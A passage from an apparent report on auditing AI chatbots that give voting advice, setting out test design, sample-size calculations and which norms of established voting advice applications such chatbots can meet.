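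The rules on advertising would guard against a danger that has not appeared in any of the tests so far, though it may be easier to set them before parties start paying. Internal policies are a weaker safeguard because each company decides how strict to make them. A company that chooses and pays its auditor gives that auditor a reason to be lenient. Erikson says regulation must not prescribe a "right" way to vote, but an auditor cannot measure the accuracy of a recommendation without deciding which party is right for a given set of views. The auditor can reduce this problem by publishing the benchmark and testing against several, but can't eliminate it.

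Gemenis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and voting advice applications*, objects to any use of machine learning to match voters with parties or candidates, because an opaque model may rely on accidental patterns in its training data without researchers being able to tell, and users cannot hold its makers to account. His examples include a Finnish tool from 2015 that set its weights partly by candidates' press coverage and whether they already held office, which put challengers at a disadvantage. Others could identify the flaw because the designers had described what went into the weights. Gemenis would also have people decide where parties stand on each statement, which they can do fairly quickly when there are only a few parties and statements. He is more hopeful about using AI to find issues that matter to the public and to explain difficult statements.

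In his January 2024 review, he doubts the validity of text-analysis methods that are weaker than current language models. Outsiders can also test an opaque tool by checking its results. But a test covers only the cases someone tried, while anyone who knows a tool's formula can work out its result for every possible user. The older tools are not always that open either. Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026), in *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, used a freedom of information request to investigate how robust a Danish tool's algorithm was.

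### A test, step by step

According to *Polistemics* (2026), no standardised audit exists for tools that explain party positions to voters. The studies described so far contain most of the parts such an audit would need, but none combined them all.

The tester should begin with the official list of parties on the ballot, using a separate list for each constituency or municipality where the ballots differ. Any recommendation of a party that isn't on the list is an error, which the tester can establish without a matching rule. This check takes little effort, and keus.nl would have failed it immediately.

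The next task is to check what the chatbot reports about each party's position on each statement. The tester first collects the parties' programmes and any answers they have given to a voting advice application, then marks where these documents give a clear position. Where they don't, the chatbot should reply that the party has no clear position. Without this step, a tester could penalise a chatbot for giving this correct reply, as the comparison of wahl.chat with the Wahl-O-Mat sometimes did. Replies that reverse a party's position should also be counted separately, since they do more harm than a mistaken "neutral".

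The *Polistemics* benchmark tests whether models stay faithful to the evidence, treat parties impartially and express a suitable degree of certainty. It gives them deliberately imperfect information about the parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Three state-of-the-art models had trouble in specific situations where the evidence was inconclusive. Some of these difficulties differed by party, and the models' prior assumptions and the language affected them.

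Recommendations should be tested only after the chatbot's knowledge of party positions, because the tester can then tell whether bad advice comes from wrong positions or from poor matching. The test needs two samples of voter profiles. One should contain the same number of voters for every party, so that there are enough to estimate the error rate for even the smallest party. The other should come from a representative survey, which includes the mixed views of real people, to estimate how many users would get poor advice. The Dutch authority used something like the first sample, and Atkinson and Saproza used the second. Some profiles should differ in only one detail, to show which details change the recommendation. A few should contain no political views, to test whether the chatbot asks a question instead of recommending a party.

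The tester should fix the benchmark, meaning the party positions and the matching rule, before looking at any replies. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to choose the rule that makes the chatbot look best or worst. The tester should then recalculate the results with other rules, because there is no standard one. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) notes that almost every country matches voters in a different way.

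Even the two best-known tools can rank parties differently from the same answers. As Gemenis describes it, StemWijzer gives a point for an identical answer and nothing otherwise, while the Wahl-O-Mat also gives partial credit for answers that are one step apart. Suppose a voter agrees with four statements. Party A agrees with two of them and disagrees with two, while party B agrees with one and is neutral on three. The Wahl-O-Mat's rule ranks B first, by 62.5% to 50%, but StemWijzer's ranks A first, by two points to one.

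If a voter has the same best match under every reasonable rule, a chatbot that names a different party gives the clearest evidence of error. For other voters, the tester should accept any party that comes first under at least one of the rules, but also check whether the chatbot keeps favouring the same party in these cases, as several models did in Japan. Comparing established tools also helps set a pass mark. If two of them agree on the best match for 80% of voters, it would be unreasonable to require a chatbot to agree with either of them for 95%.

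The tester should then run each profile several times, in several wordings and in every language that many voters use. If the prompt lists the parties, the tester should shuffle their order. Some versions should read like real messages, with a sentence or two about rents and no numbers. Others should include a scripted follow-up question, because chatbots that decline at first often recommend a party later. To separate the effect of wording from chance, the tester can compare how often the recommended party changes between two wordings with how often it changes between two runs of the same wording.

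For each party, the results should show how many of the voters who match it best got that party, another party or a refusal. They should also show how many other voters the chatbot sent to that party. If a study counts refusals as errors, readers can't distinguish voters who got no advice from voters who got bad advice. A chatbot can also look accurate by answering only the easy cases if the study leaves refusals out.

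The tester must also record the exact model version, the date, the location, whether search was on, any memory of earlier conversations and, if known, the hidden instructions. Liberties recorded its test conditions in detail and had two researchers code the replies independently, but its preliminary report identifies the models only as the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. A developer can change the model behind a free version, so another team might be unable to repeat the test.

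A test run months before an election is a poor guide to the advice voters will get in the last week of the campaign, because by then parties may have published new programmes and developers may have replaced the model. Testers should therefore repeat at least a short version of the test near the election. They would also be wise to publish the method and party positions beforehand but keep the test profiles secret until after the vote, so that developers can't tune the chatbot to those profiles.

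### How many voters a test needs

Even a well-designed test gives an uncertain result if it is too small. For a share p measured in n independent answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

In the Dutch test, one or two parties received 56% of the recommendations. With 200 independent answers, the margin of error for that figure would be about 7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 63%. With 1,500 answers, the margin would be about 2.5 points.

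This formula assumes that each answer provides new information, which repeated runs of one profile do not. Suppose a tester runs 20 profiles ten times each. If a chatbot gives the same party in all ten runs of a profile, the 200 answers are worth only 20, and the margin is about 22 points. In general, the number of independent answers that the sample is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per profile and r is the correlation between runs of the same profile, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers are worth about 36, for a margin of 16 points. Gemini named the same party to 85% of the German voters in a second run, so a high correlation is realistic. Liberties' 200 replies came from only five sets of beliefs, which makes them useful for finding failures but not for estimating a general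 error rate.

A few repeated runs are necessary to measure how stable the advice is. Beyond that, money is better spent on additional profiles.

Estimating results for individual parties takes a far larger sample than estimating the overall figure. In a test with 1,500 independent profiles divided equally among 15 parties, each party has 100. If the chatbot misses 40% of a party's voters, the margin of error for that party is almost 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 takes about 370 profiles per party, or about 5,500 in all. That is more than most studies have used, but it is feasible with automated testing.

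The margin of error accounts only for chance. If all the profiles come from one questionnaire, or the tester words every opinion in a single way, the result from 5,500 profiles will be precise but may not hold for other questionnaires or wordings.

### Which norms of the older tools a chatbot can meet

An AI voting aid can meet nearly all the norms in the Lausanne Declaration if its makers leave the matching to an ordinary formula. They can publish the formula and the party positions, let the parties correct mistakes, include everyone on the ballot and disclose who funds the tool. The language model then explains statements and answers questions. These explanations still need testing, because a slanted one can change a voter's answer before it enters the formula.

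A general chatbot can meet some of the same norms. Its developer can have it work from the official list of parties, link to the documents behind each position, apply the same refusal policy to every party's voters, and label paid content. The chatbot can also ask voters what they care about before it compares parties, and tell them which issues the comparison covers. All of this is possible with existing technology, and outside testers can check all of it.

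When a general chatbot generates the match between a voter and the parties as text, voters cannot recalculate the result or count on getting the same ranking twice. Parties cannot approve its descriptions of them in advance, because it writes new ones for each user. Voters also do not all answer the same questions. This is partly an advantage, since they can raise issues that an editorial team left out, but two people with identical opinions may get different advice because they mentioned different issues.

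Independence is also harder to establish. The public can find out who pays for the Wahl-O-Mat and who helped write its statements. A chatbot's developer makes many decisions in training that could affect its advice, and outsiders see few of them. Erikson warns that an owner could promote particular parties, and that the US government could influence elections abroad through its power over American companies. Tests so far have found neither, but voters have no way to rule them out.

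A general chatbot could avoid several of these limits by passing the voter's answers to a published formula, such as one from an existing voting advice application, and reporting the result unchanged. The ranking would then be reproducible, and the parties could check their positions. The chatbot would still have to turn ordinary sentences into answers, and a tester would need to examine that step closely. For example, a voter who writes that rents are out of control has not said whether she wants a rent cap or more building. If the chatbot guesses, the formula will match her to a party using an opinion she may not hold.
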